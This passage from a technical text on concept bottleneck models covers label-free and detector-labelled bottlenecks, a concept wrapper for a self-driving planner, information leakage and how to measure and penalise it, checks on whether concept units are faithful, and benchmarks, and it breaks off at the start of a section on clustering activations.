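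The residual also makes a model harder to correct. In one experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on pictures in which a class always appeared with a misleading concept, such as tables with dogs, and tested them on pictures without that concept. They then set the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate. Averaged over ten such cases, accuracy on the affected class rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the concept-only model, and from 65.7% to 71.3% for the hybrid, whose residual could still pass on information about the misleading concept.

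This edit changes the model for every future input, unlike an intervention on a single picture. The user also doesn't need to know the flaw in advance. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers looked at the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and deleted those that seemed out of place, without seeing the model's accuracy. They took 34 seconds per model on average. Across nine models, accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Retraining on pictures from the test conditions reached 82.4%, but requires having such pictures.

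### Writing and filtering the concept list

Where no expert list of concepts existed, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the names from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. They collected everything it listed as a part, property, material or broader category of each class, such as "whiskers" for "cat". The approach depends on the class names being common words. When Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried it on the bird dataset, which includes species such as the groove-billed ani, the resulting model was 2% accurate.

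A language model works better for such names. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the features included orange fins and a long, flowing tail. They used the same two worked examples in the prompt for every dataset, ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. Accuracy on the birds was 74% with the list from GPT-3.

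The raw lists contain duplicates, class names and things that no picture shows, so Oikarinen and colleagues filtered them in five steps. For CIFAR-10 they started with 177 concepts:

| Concepts removed | Examples | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too close in meaning to a class name (similarity above 0.85) | "a car", "truck driver" | 164 |
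| Too close to another concept (above 0.9) | "the ocean", because "the sea" was already there | 154 |
| Weak CLIP scores even on the best-matching training images | "passengers", "legs" | 147 |
| Not learned accurately by the projection | "a bed", "a wheel" | 142 |

The second filter prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". Without any filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". The fourth filter is less dependable because it measures what CLIP can detect. It removed "legs" as absent from the CIFAR-10 images, although many of them show horses and deer.

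Filtering made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 86.3% with all five filters and 86.6% with none, so users can't rely on accuracy to judge whether a concept list is well chosen. Oikarinen and colleagues set the cut-offs largely by trial and error. Other fields need different cut-offs and models. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) generated candidate concepts with GPT-4o and filtered them with a version of CLIP trained on medical images. The paper allowed names of up to 50 characters and dropped any concept whose similarity to every training image was below 0.2.

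The list also varies from one run to the next. Oikarinen and colleagues generated a second list for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a new model on it. Both models reached 71.9% accuracy. Their explanations of the same picture sometimes used noticeably different concepts and weights, all of them relevant, so a user who reads one explanation is seeing one of several that would have served equally well.

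### Scores from an image-text model

The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues needs no concept labels from people, and unlike the CLIP shortcut above, it works with any encoder. CLIP acts as a teacher. For each concept i, CLIP scores every training image by its similarity to the concept's name, which gives a long list P_i. The projection scores the same images from the frozen encoder's activations, which gives a second list q_i. Training adjusts the projection until the two lists agree:

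minimise −Σ_i (q̄_i³ · P̄_i³) / (‖q̄_i³‖ ‖P̄_i³‖) over h.

The bars mean that each list has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number is then cubed, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of the cubed lists. Cubing gives the clearest examples the most weight. An image three standard deviations above the mean gets the value 27, while an image one standard deviation above it gets 1. The similarity therefore depends mostly on whether the projection finds the images that show the concept most strongly, and little on small differences among the others. The fifth filter removes any concept whose similarity on held-out images stays below 0.45.

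The procedure took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics card, depending on the dataset. Most of that time went into computing the activations of CLIP and the encoder, which can be stored and reused for another concept list. For ImageNet, the model had 4,505 concepts, and each class used between 25 and 35 of them. Its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the unrestricted network.

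Such losses come only partly from the concepts. On the scene dataset Places365, the label-free CBM scored 43.7% and the unrestricted network 48.6%. When Oikarinen and colleagues let the predictor use any number of concepts, accuracy rose to 48.3%, so nearly all the loss came from keeping the predictor sparse. But the dense version is not a real alternative, because its decisions can be hard to interpret. In the example they examined from a dense ImageNet model, the ten most important concepts accounted for almost none of the decision.

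On the bird images, Oikarinen and colleagues compared the 74.3% accuracy of their label-free CBM with 59.6% for the earlier post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. This overstates the label-free CBM's advantage, because it started from a more accurate unrestricted network (76.7%, against 61.2% for the post-hoc CBM). Each method lost about two points relative to its own unrestricted network.

Users can intervene on a label-free CBM as on any other. The model classified one ImageNet picture of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, because its score for "a hat" was too high, and setting that score to zero corrected the answer. Oikarinen and colleagues also edited the predictor's weights by hand. To separate hampers from shopping baskets, they strengthened the link from "made of rope or string" to "hamper" and weakened its link to "shopping basket". Five such edits changed only ten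 weights in total. They corrected 38 of the 50,000 validation pictures and made 17 others wrong, a small net gain. These methods could not fix some other mistakes. Telling two species of spider or snake apart, for example, may depend on patterns that are hard to put into words, in which case no concept on the list will help.

The label-free CBM suits everyday photographs that have no concept labels, since CLIP is strong on such images. For specialised data such as medical images, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using expert labels if they exist. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) uses neither CLIP nor human labels, and converts more than 40 image classifiers into CBMs. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) and *AnyBottle* (2026) instead start from units discovered in the encoder.

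### Labels from an object detector

CLIP scores a whole picture without locating the concept in it. It also scores names that no picture could show. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) found "loud music" among the concepts of a label-free CBM. It replaced CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase, draws boxes around the matching parts of an image, and gives each box a confidence score.

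A language model first writes a list of visual features for each class. The detector then searches each training picture for the features on its class's list. A feature counts as present if at least one box has a confidence above 0.15, and a concept that never gets a box drops out altogether. These on/off labels take the place of human ones in the concept loss L_C from the previous section:

minimise Σ L_C(h(g(x)), c) over h, with g frozen.

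During training, Srivastava and colleagues sometimes cropped a picture to one of its boxes and kept only that box's concept as the label. Cropping a moderate share of the pictures made little difference to accuracy on the bird images, but cropping all of them reduced it from 75.7% to 72.3%.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels for the bird attributes with human labels. The detector found 97% of the attributes that were present, but only 72% of its positive labels were correct. It also looks only for features on the list for the picture's own class. If the language model leaves "yellow belly" off the list for one species, every bird of that species is labelled as lacking a yellow belly, whatever the photograph shows. The labels therefore contain some information about the correct class, as they did in the language-model bottleneck of Sun and colleagues, and this may account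 for part of the accuracy.

VLG-CBM also introduces a limit on the number of concepts behind each decision. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. To reach a target of 5, they relax the sparsity penalty step by step until the average is close to 5 and then delete the smallest remaining weights.

Showing only the top five of the thirty concepts a model uses may misrepresent how it reaches its answers. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class from a label-free CBM, 49% of its answers on the birds changed. The same deletion changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's answers. Limiting the number of concepts a model uses also restricts how much unrelated information can reach the predictor through their scores.

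| Dataset | Unrestricted network | Label-free CBM, 25–35 concepts per class | Label-free CBM, 5 per class | VLG-CBM, 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 65.1% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 74.3% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.0% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM was slightly more accurate than the label-free CBM with five times as many. On the birds, however, a bottleneck of 512 random projections, with five per class, reached 68.9%. The encoder in that test had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, which probably made the choice of projection less important. With CLIP as the encoder, random projections reached 25.4% and VLG-CBM 60.4%, so the concept training contributed much more there.

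People slightly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations to the label-free CBM's, giving an average rating of 3.33 on a scale where 3 meant no preference. Srivastava and colleagues ran their experiments on one consumer graphics card, though the detector must first process every training picture. VLG-CBM is the natural choice when the relevant concepts are visible parts of an object and the user wants an explanation short enough to check.

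### Wrapping the planner of a self-driving car

In all these examples the output is a class label. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, applied the idea to a planner, the network that decides where a car drives next. *Nature* published the paper in September 2026.

The planner turns camera and laser-sensor data into an internal summary of the surroundings, and its final part turns the summary into a trajectory. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) sits between these two steps and predicts concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" from the summary. The final part has to use these concepts to choose the trajectory, and the car's display shows them at the same time. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving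 cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million labelled scenes. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, whether or not they were good driving. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, puts the resulting difference in driving performance at less than 1%.

The researchers then tested whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behavior. They put CW-Net on a Motional test car and drove it on a private track with an experienced safety driver. The planner was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps. In one situation, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead.

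In another situation, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver thought the planner had stopped it. CW-Net's explanation indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. Later analysis confirmed that a separate emergency system was applying the brakes at the last moment. After seeing the explanation, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

Single cases on a track can illustrate a benefit but can't measure it. The researchers also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using scenes recorded on Las Vegas roads. According to MIT AeroAstro, the explanations made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

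Even a wrong concept can be a useful explanation if it tells the driver what the car is reacting to, as the phantom vehicle did. The source of the error is less clear. The original planner may have represented a stopped vehicle that wasn't there, as Tomov believes, or CW-Net may have misread the planner's summary. Either error would make the wrapped planner brake for the phantom. Removing the cone ruled out the driver's explanation, but to confirm Tomov's, the researchers would need to show that the original planner also brakes because it wrongly represents a vehicle.

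## Checking that a bottleneck's units carry the named concepts and nothing else

A concept score can be correct and still give the predictor information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Suppose a model has to tell tigers from zebras, and its only concept is "striped". Both animals have stripes, so the true value is 1 for both and the concept should be useless for this task. But if the network scores tigers at 0.9 and zebras at 0.6, a predictor that labels anything above 0.75 a tiger is always right. A user who checks the concept scores, counting anything above 0.5 as "present", finds no mistakes.

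Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 makes both 1, as does correcting them to their true values. The predictor then answers "tiger" every time, so if the two animals are equally common, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Correct concept values make this model worse because it relied on the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, which has nothing to do with whether the animal has stripes.

Joint training rewards this kind of leakage. Lowering a zebra's score from 0.9 to 0.6 raises its concept loss by 0.41, but if the predictor would otherwise have to guess, telling the animals apart can reduce the task loss by up to 0.69. The total loss can therefore fall even when the two losses count equally, and Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01 on the bird photographs.

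### Early evidence of leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that graded scores let a predictor use information about the task or about other concepts, and found that the natural ways of preventing this do not fully work.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* measured how much information a single score can carry. It compared models trained on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck to a predictor given that concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the true value predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.44 of an ordinary network without a bottleneck. So a single score, meant to represent one symptom, carried most of the information the network could extract about the grade.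 Sequential training, in which the task loss cannot change the scores, gave errors at most 0.09 below those from the true values.

In the paper's maps of which pixels affect each score, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This also happened with independently trained models, so the task loss cannot be the only cause. The species-wide labels may be another cause, since anything that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour. The paper cautions that such pixel maps may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

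In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that training the predictor on predicted probabilities instead of true labels improved the answers but made the concepts less accurate and the interventions less useful. They named two causes of leakage, a concept list that is too short for the task and concept predictors that are too simple. One of their remedies passes on only on/off values, which removes the gap between tigers and zebras. Another predicts the concepts in sequence, so each prediction can use the earlier ones.

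On/off values can still carry a hidden signal, but only if some of them are wrong. For example, the network would have to mark zebras as not striped, and anyone who compared the concepts with their labels would notice.

### Two leakage scores

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage using two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y in bits, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. The mutual information I(a; b) is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

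The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what the predicted score ĉᵢ reveals about the answer with what the true concept value cᵢ reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

With equal numbers of tigers and zebras, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "striped" is always 1, so it carries no information about the animal. The score identifies the animal, so it carries 1 bit. The CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

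The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two concepts have in common in the model than in the labels. Papers scale this excess differently. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ))).

If the model also has the concept "has hooves" and scores it at 0.95 for zebras and 0.05 for tigers, the "striped" score determines the "has hooves" score. The true labels share no information, because the "striped" label is the same for both animals. Each score takes two equally common values and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the ICL is also 1.

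Parisini and colleagues found that the two scores strongly predict how a model responds to interventions, better than earlier measures do. This makes sense because an intervention replaces a unit's value with the concept's true value, which deletes any other information the unit carried. If the predictor relied on that information, the correction can make its output worse.

Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to weak training on the concept labels, an incomplete concept list and a predictor of the wrong form. For example, a linear predictor cannot express the rule that a class has exactly one of two properties, so joint training can lower the task loss by distorting the concept scores instead. They also examined concept embedding models, whose vectors leak information about the task by design, and found leakage between concepts there too.

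The first model from Moreau and colleagues classified news articles from a picture and a summary with 98.1% accuracy, close to the 98.5% of a network without a bottleneck. The concepts it detected worst leaked the most information about the task and also tended to share the most information with other concepts. Moreau and colleagues then turned the CTL into a training loss, adding the squared excess to the model's loss, which reduced leakage drastically. To compensate for the lost flexibility, they replaced the linear predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept and adds up the results.

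Both scores need true concept labels, and neither counts information contained in those labels as leakage. For example, VLG-CBM's labels contain information about the species, but a unit that reproduces them gets a low CTL. A unit also gets a CTL of zero if it loses 0.2 bits about the answer by detecting its concept poorly and gains 0.2 bits from elsewhere. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-theoretic measure of what concept representations encode beyond the named concepts.

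### Penalising the extra information

The usual concept loss trains each score to predict its concept but does not penalize other information in the score. Many models pass logits to the predictor, and when a concept is present, logits of 4 and 8 give concept losses of 0.018 and 0.0003. Both losses are close to zero, but a predictor can easily distinguish the two logits, so a logit's size can carry information beyond whether the concept is present.

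Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty for such differences. Each concept score sⱼ gets a fixed target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training minimises

Σ [L_Y + β L_C + γ Σⱼ (sⱼ − tⱼ)²],

where the outer sum runs over the training examples. The logits 4 and 8 now incur penalties of 1 and 25, so the model has a reason to give all striped animals the same score. It also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small remaining differences hard to use. Almudévar and colleagues call the result a minimal concept bottleneck model.

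To test it, they left some known properties of each picture out of the concept list. They then trained one classifier to predict a left-out property from the true concept labels, and another to predict it from both those labels and the model's scores. The leakage figures below measure how much the scores reduced uncertainty about the left-out properties that matter for the task. The minimal models are those with the strongest penalty.

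| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

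In the first two datasets, which show simple objects in controlled scenes, the model must predict an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size. Those concepts carry little information about shape, so 30% and 25% are the accuracies a real bottleneck should achieve, and the CBM's perfect accuracy came from leakage. The CBM's scores even contained information useless for the task, such as the object's orientation, and the minimal models removed all of it.

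The minimal models detected the named concepts about as well as before, losing at most half a percentage point. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of an ordinary CBM but reduced that of the minimal models. A light or medium penalty worked best. On the animal photographs, where little information had leaked in any model, the methods responded to corrections almost identically.

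The remedy barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images. Users must also choose γ without knowing which properties their concept list omits.

### The case for some leakage

A model whose units carry only the named concepts is still useless for most purposes if it identifies the right shape just 30% of the time. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most real concept lists are incomplete, so a model without leakage must give up accuracy. It proposes controlling where the extra information goes instead of removing it.

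It calls leakage benign under two conditions. The scores must contain all the information about the answer that the concept list misses, and their information about a named concept must sit in a separate part that an intervention can replace without changing the rest. The leak in the tiger and zebra example fails the second condition, because correcting "striped" erases the difference between the animals. If an extra neuron recorded that difference, the user could set "striped" to 1 and the predictor could still identify the animal.

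The hybrid bottleneck has such extra neurons, but earlier work found that correcting its concepts had little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third loss, which is the task loss after setting every concept to its true value:

minimise Σ [L_Y(f(ĉ, r), y) + λ L_C(ĉ, c) + λ_int L_Y(f(c, r), y)].

Here r stands for the extra neurons. The last term trains the predictor on true concept values, as independent training does, but lets r supply information those values lack. The paper suggests that the predictor then uses the concept neurons because this is simpler than encoding the same concepts again in r.

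In the main test, the models had labels for only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained CBM reached 47.6% accuracy, while a hybrid with 500 extra neurons and the new loss reached 73.3%. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid was also more accurate when a user corrected concepts. The paper then compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five were for concepts also in the independent CBM's top five, compared with 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained with different seeds and 2.0 for the hybrid without the new loss.

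This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions. It is weaker evidence that users can understand the hybrid, because the comparison covers only five weights per species, and the 500 extra neurons can together outweigh them. When the hybrid is right and the independent model is wrong, those unnamed neurons are probably the reason. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that an incomplete concept list cannot fully explain any model. The paper also accepts that leakage may make interventions fail on unfamiliar data and may let a predictor rely on misleading cues.

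A radiologist who wants to give a model hints may prefer the hybrid, but an auditor who must show that a decision depended only on listed factors needs a real bottleneck. In both cases, extra information is easier to deal with in separate neurons than when it is mixed into the score for a named concept such as "striped".

### Why random concepts give accurate answers

The units discussed so far at least detect their concepts, but those in a post-hoc model may not. The model's accuracy cannot show whether they do, because a bottleneck of random projections, whose units are random weighted sums of the activation, can be nearly as accurate as one with carefully chosen concepts.

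A predictor can reproduce the original network's output even from meaningless concept scores. For example, if an activation has two numbers, z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, two random "concepts" might compute 2z₁ + z₂ = 7 and z₁ − z₂ = 2. Adding the two scores gives 3z₁ = 9, so z₁ is 3 and z₂ must be 1. The predictor can therefore recover the activation from the scores and produce the same output as the original network.

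Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out the general case. Suppose the activations have d numbers but vary in only m independent ways, so that z = Us, where s is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. A random matrix P produces the scores c = Pz. With at least m scores, the predictor can compute

z = U (PU)⁺ c,

where (PU)⁺ is the matrix that undoes multiplication by PU. If the original network's last step is Wz, the predictor only needs the weights W U (PU)⁺. Activations in real networks lie close to curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the activation has numbers. For these, a version of a theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that enough random projections nearly preserve the distances between activations. The number needed can be much smaller than d.

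As Schmalwasser and colleagues added random projections in their CIFAR-100 experiments, accuracy approached that of the unrestricted network. Post-hoc models with real concept lists performed only slightly better than models with the same number of random units.

Recovering an activation usually takes many scores at once, which may be why random projections did so badly when Srivastava and colleagues tested them with CLIP and five concepts per class.

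### The linearity problem

Many post-hoc models compute the concept scores from an activation z as W_c z, and the answer's logits as W_f W_c z. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on z. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem. The concept list restricts such a model only if the list has too few concepts, or concepts too similar to one another, to preserve the information in z.

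They demonstrated it with two lists of concepts unrelated to the images, one of random letter strings and the other of words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. Linear models using these lists were still more than 85% accurate on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Their explanations might attribute the classification of a dog photograph to the word "jurisprudentes".

To fix this, they compute the concept scores with a small two-layer network that sets negative values to zero between its layers, so the matrices no longer merge into one. With this change, replacing a relevant concept list with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. To recover some of the accuracy lost to the change, they also trained the predictor to imitate a linear classifier on the activations, which raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 82.3% to 85.5%.

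The concept list now matters, but accuracy with random strings is still roughly 60%, far above the 1% expected from guessing. CLIP-like models assign a vector even to a meaningless string, so an image's similarity to that vector contains information about the image. Tapli and colleagues recommend testing their models further for leakage.

They also offer a check to run before training. It converts an image's 100 highest concept scores into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and at most 4.61 (using natural logarithms). On the 100-class ImageNet, the relevant list averaged 3.66, a list about Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the birds, even the human-written attributes scored 4.31, so the check is more useful for rejecting a clearly unsuitable list than for choosing between two reasonable ones.

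### Two ways to train a false unit

A unit is faithful if it responds to the concept it is named for on the data where it is used. Schmalwasser and colleagues found two main reasons why a post-hoc unit may not be faithful, one for each of the two usual sources of concept labels.

If the labels come from another dataset, its pictures may look different from those in the task. A unit that learned "striped" from fabric samples may respond to something else in photographs of animals, even though the word means the same in both. A result from statistics shows that the error on the task's pictures is at most the sum of the error on the concept pictures, half a measure of the distance between the two datasets, and terms that are small or constant under Schmalwasser and colleagues' assumptions.

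The distance is easy to estimate by training a classifier to tell from an activation which dataset a picture belongs to. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the distance is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. In tests with four versions of a synthetic dataset, the estimated distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the units' actual errors. The check needs no concept labels for the task's pictures. A large distance suggests that the units may be wrong but doesn't prove it, since the two datasets may differ in ways that don't affect the concept.

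If another model labels the task's own pictures, the danger is that its mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if 300 of 1,000 photographs show water and 200 of those also show a boat, a labelling model that marks "boat" wherever there is water is wrong on only 10% of the photographs. But a unit trained on its labels learns to detect water instead of boats.

Random labelling mistakes are much less harmful. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, pictures with a boat have an average label of 0.75, and pictures without one have an average of 0.25. Given enough pictures, a linear unit fitted to these labels produces scores half as far apart as it would with correct labels, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups.

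According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, the unit that best fits the faulty labels c̃ also best fits the true labels c when the average of (c̃ − c)z is zero, where z is the activation. This holds if the errors are unrelated to the activation and average to zero. Random flips do not cancel exactly, because a present concept can only lose its label and an absent one can only gain it, but the remaining error weakens the unit without changing its direction. The water mistakes, however, always push the unit towards the same wrong feature.

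### Units that fail behind a perfect predictor

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether a model can predict classes well even when its units don't match their named concepts. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object's shape, colour and texture are known, and so is the rule that maps these concepts to classes. For example, an object that is red, striped and square belongs to the class "red striped square".

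They trained concept units in several ways and tested each set with two predictors, one that learned its weights from the units' scores, as post-hoc models normally do, and one that applied the correct rule. With 36 classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.03.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned predictor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, the task's own kind of picture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
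| True labels, abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 (another image model) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned predictor is almost perfect in every row because it doesn't depend on the units' names. If the "red" unit responds to blue objects and the "blue" unit to red ones, training swaps their weights. The correct rule assumes each unit matches its name, so it fails. The units trained on abstract patterns had been 98% accurate on those patterns, so testing them there would not have revealed the problem.

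The last row also shows that average concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO rarely recognised the concepts in these drawings. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a unit that nearly always outputs "absent" is usually right. If each object has 3 of 12 possible properties, always predicting "absent" is 75% accurate but gives no information about the object. It is better to measure separately the share of present concepts that are detected and the share of detections that are correct.

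The units trained on labels with 25% random errors passed both tests, as expected. But their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference directions for the concepts, compared with 0.96 for units trained on correct labels from the task's own pictures. When activations vary in few dimensions, very different directions can produce nearly the same scores. A low cosine similarity is therefore a poor reason to reject a unit that detects its concept on new pictures.

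Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations, with the lowest correlation ranked best. On Elements, Grounding DINO produced the worst result with the correct rule, even though it had the lowest average correlation, 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. When the correlations differ this little, the size of the errors and which concepts they affect probably matter more.

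Elements is also an unfair test for models trained on photographs. Grounding DINO's labels for real birds were much better, though they still contained errors. The experiment shows that a predictor can be perfect even when its units are false, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Benchmarks with known concepts

On real data, it is often unclear whether the model or the labels are at fault. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and listed the ten datasets those papers used most. Each dataset had at least one of four problems: noisy labels, missing labels, subjective concepts or no practical reason to correct a concept. The bird dataset, which appeared in 72 of the papers, had all four.

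Their alternative, released in June 2026, generates data from a known rule. One benchmark contains 7,680 cartoon robots with nine body-part concepts, such as a square or round head, and the rule determines whether a robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". Researchers can choose which parts the rule uses, make a concept rare, or blur the image until the knees are no longer visible. They can also divide foot shape into ten finer concepts or present the robots as text. To test for leakage, they can hide a concept that the rule needs and check whether the model's accuracy falls, as it should, or stays high because other information is passing through the bottleneck.

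In the other benchmark, the model classifies completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. There are 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. High concept accuracy is not enough when the answer depends on this many concepts. If each concept has an independent error rate of 1%, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷, or 24%, of the valid boards.

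Skirzyński and colleagues also measure whether the concepts are useful. For a model that assists an expert, they compare its accuracy after corrections with that of an ordinary network. For a model that handles routine cases alone, they subtract the average share of concepts a person has to check from the share of cases the model settles. If a person checks an average of 2.7 concepts per board, or 10% of them, and the model then settles 40% of the boards, it saves 40% − 10% = 30% of the work. Leakage lowers these scores indirectly, since corrections help less when the predictor relies on something other than the concepts.

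Such benchmarks help explain why a method fails. Success on robots does not show that the same method will detect bone spurs, so a model still needs checks on its own data.

### The order of the checks

The easiest checks need no concept labels. A developer can replace the concept list with the same number of random directions and refit the predictor with the same limit on its weights. If accuracy barely changes, it can't show whether the units carry the named concepts. When the concept examples come from another dataset, the developer can also test how easily a classifier distinguishes their activations from those of the task data.

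The next step is to label some of the task's pictures by hand and test each unit on them. A random sample of 200 pictures contains only about ten examples of a concept that occurs in 5% of them, so it is better to collect examples for each concept separately, including difficult cases such as water without boats. Units that fail need better training data. Their leakage can be measured later, since any other information in a "boat" score hardly matters if the score doesn't detect boats.

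With concept labels, the developer can then train a second predictor on the true concept values and run it on the model's scores. If the second predictor does much worse than the model's own, the model's predictor is using information in the scores other than the named concepts. Both false units and leakage can cause this, so the test of individual units comes first.

The leakage scores can then show which of the remaining units carry extra information. Finally, the developer can set more and more concepts to their true values and measure the accuracy each time. If the accuracy falls, the developer can penalise the extra information, or move it into separate neurons if the task needs it.

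## Clustering the activations of an image encoder

Clustering follows the bottom-up workflow, in which we group the activations first and then name the concepts. For example, a cluster of activations from zebra flanks, striped shirts and pedestrian crossings may turn out to represent "striped".

To extract concepts by clustering, the researcher chooses a layer, decides which parts of the images to encode, collects and normalises the activations, clusters them, drops outliers and inspects the members of each cluster. Each of these choices can change which concepts appear.

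### Layers, pieces and normalisation

Early layers of an image network respond mostly to colours, edges and textures, and late layers to objects and their parts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) compared several layers of the image classifier Inception-V3 and chose a late one as the best compromise between textures and objects. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) found problems with using only an early or only a late layer on artificial pictures of letters and symbols. One cluster from an early layer mixed yellow, green and black edges. No cluster from a late layer matched the symbols "*" and "+", which were irrelevant to the classification, and the clusters for other shapes extended beyond the shapes' outlines. Combining four layers from different depths largely avoided both problems.

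The activations to be clustered can come from whole images, segments or patches. Whole images are the simplest, but a picture of a zebra on grass gets a single activation for everything in it, so the clusters tend to match kinds of scene. Segments follow visible boundaries and can isolate a wheel or an area of fur, but the encoder has to process cut-out fragments unlike the pictures it was trained on. Patches don't need to be cut out if the researcher uses the vectors that an image network keeps for each position. These vectors also show where a concept is, but only on a coarse grid, and each is influenced by the area around its patch.

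Normalisation matters because most clustering algorithms compare activations by distance, so neurons with large outputs count for more. Dividing each activation by its length keeps only its direction, which makes (4, 1) and (8, 2) identical. This helps if the length reflects something irrelevant, such as the photograph's contrast, but loses information if the length shows how strongly a concept is present. When a researcher joins activations from several layers, normalising each layer's activations keeps the layer with the largest values from dominating the distances.

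### K-means on six activations

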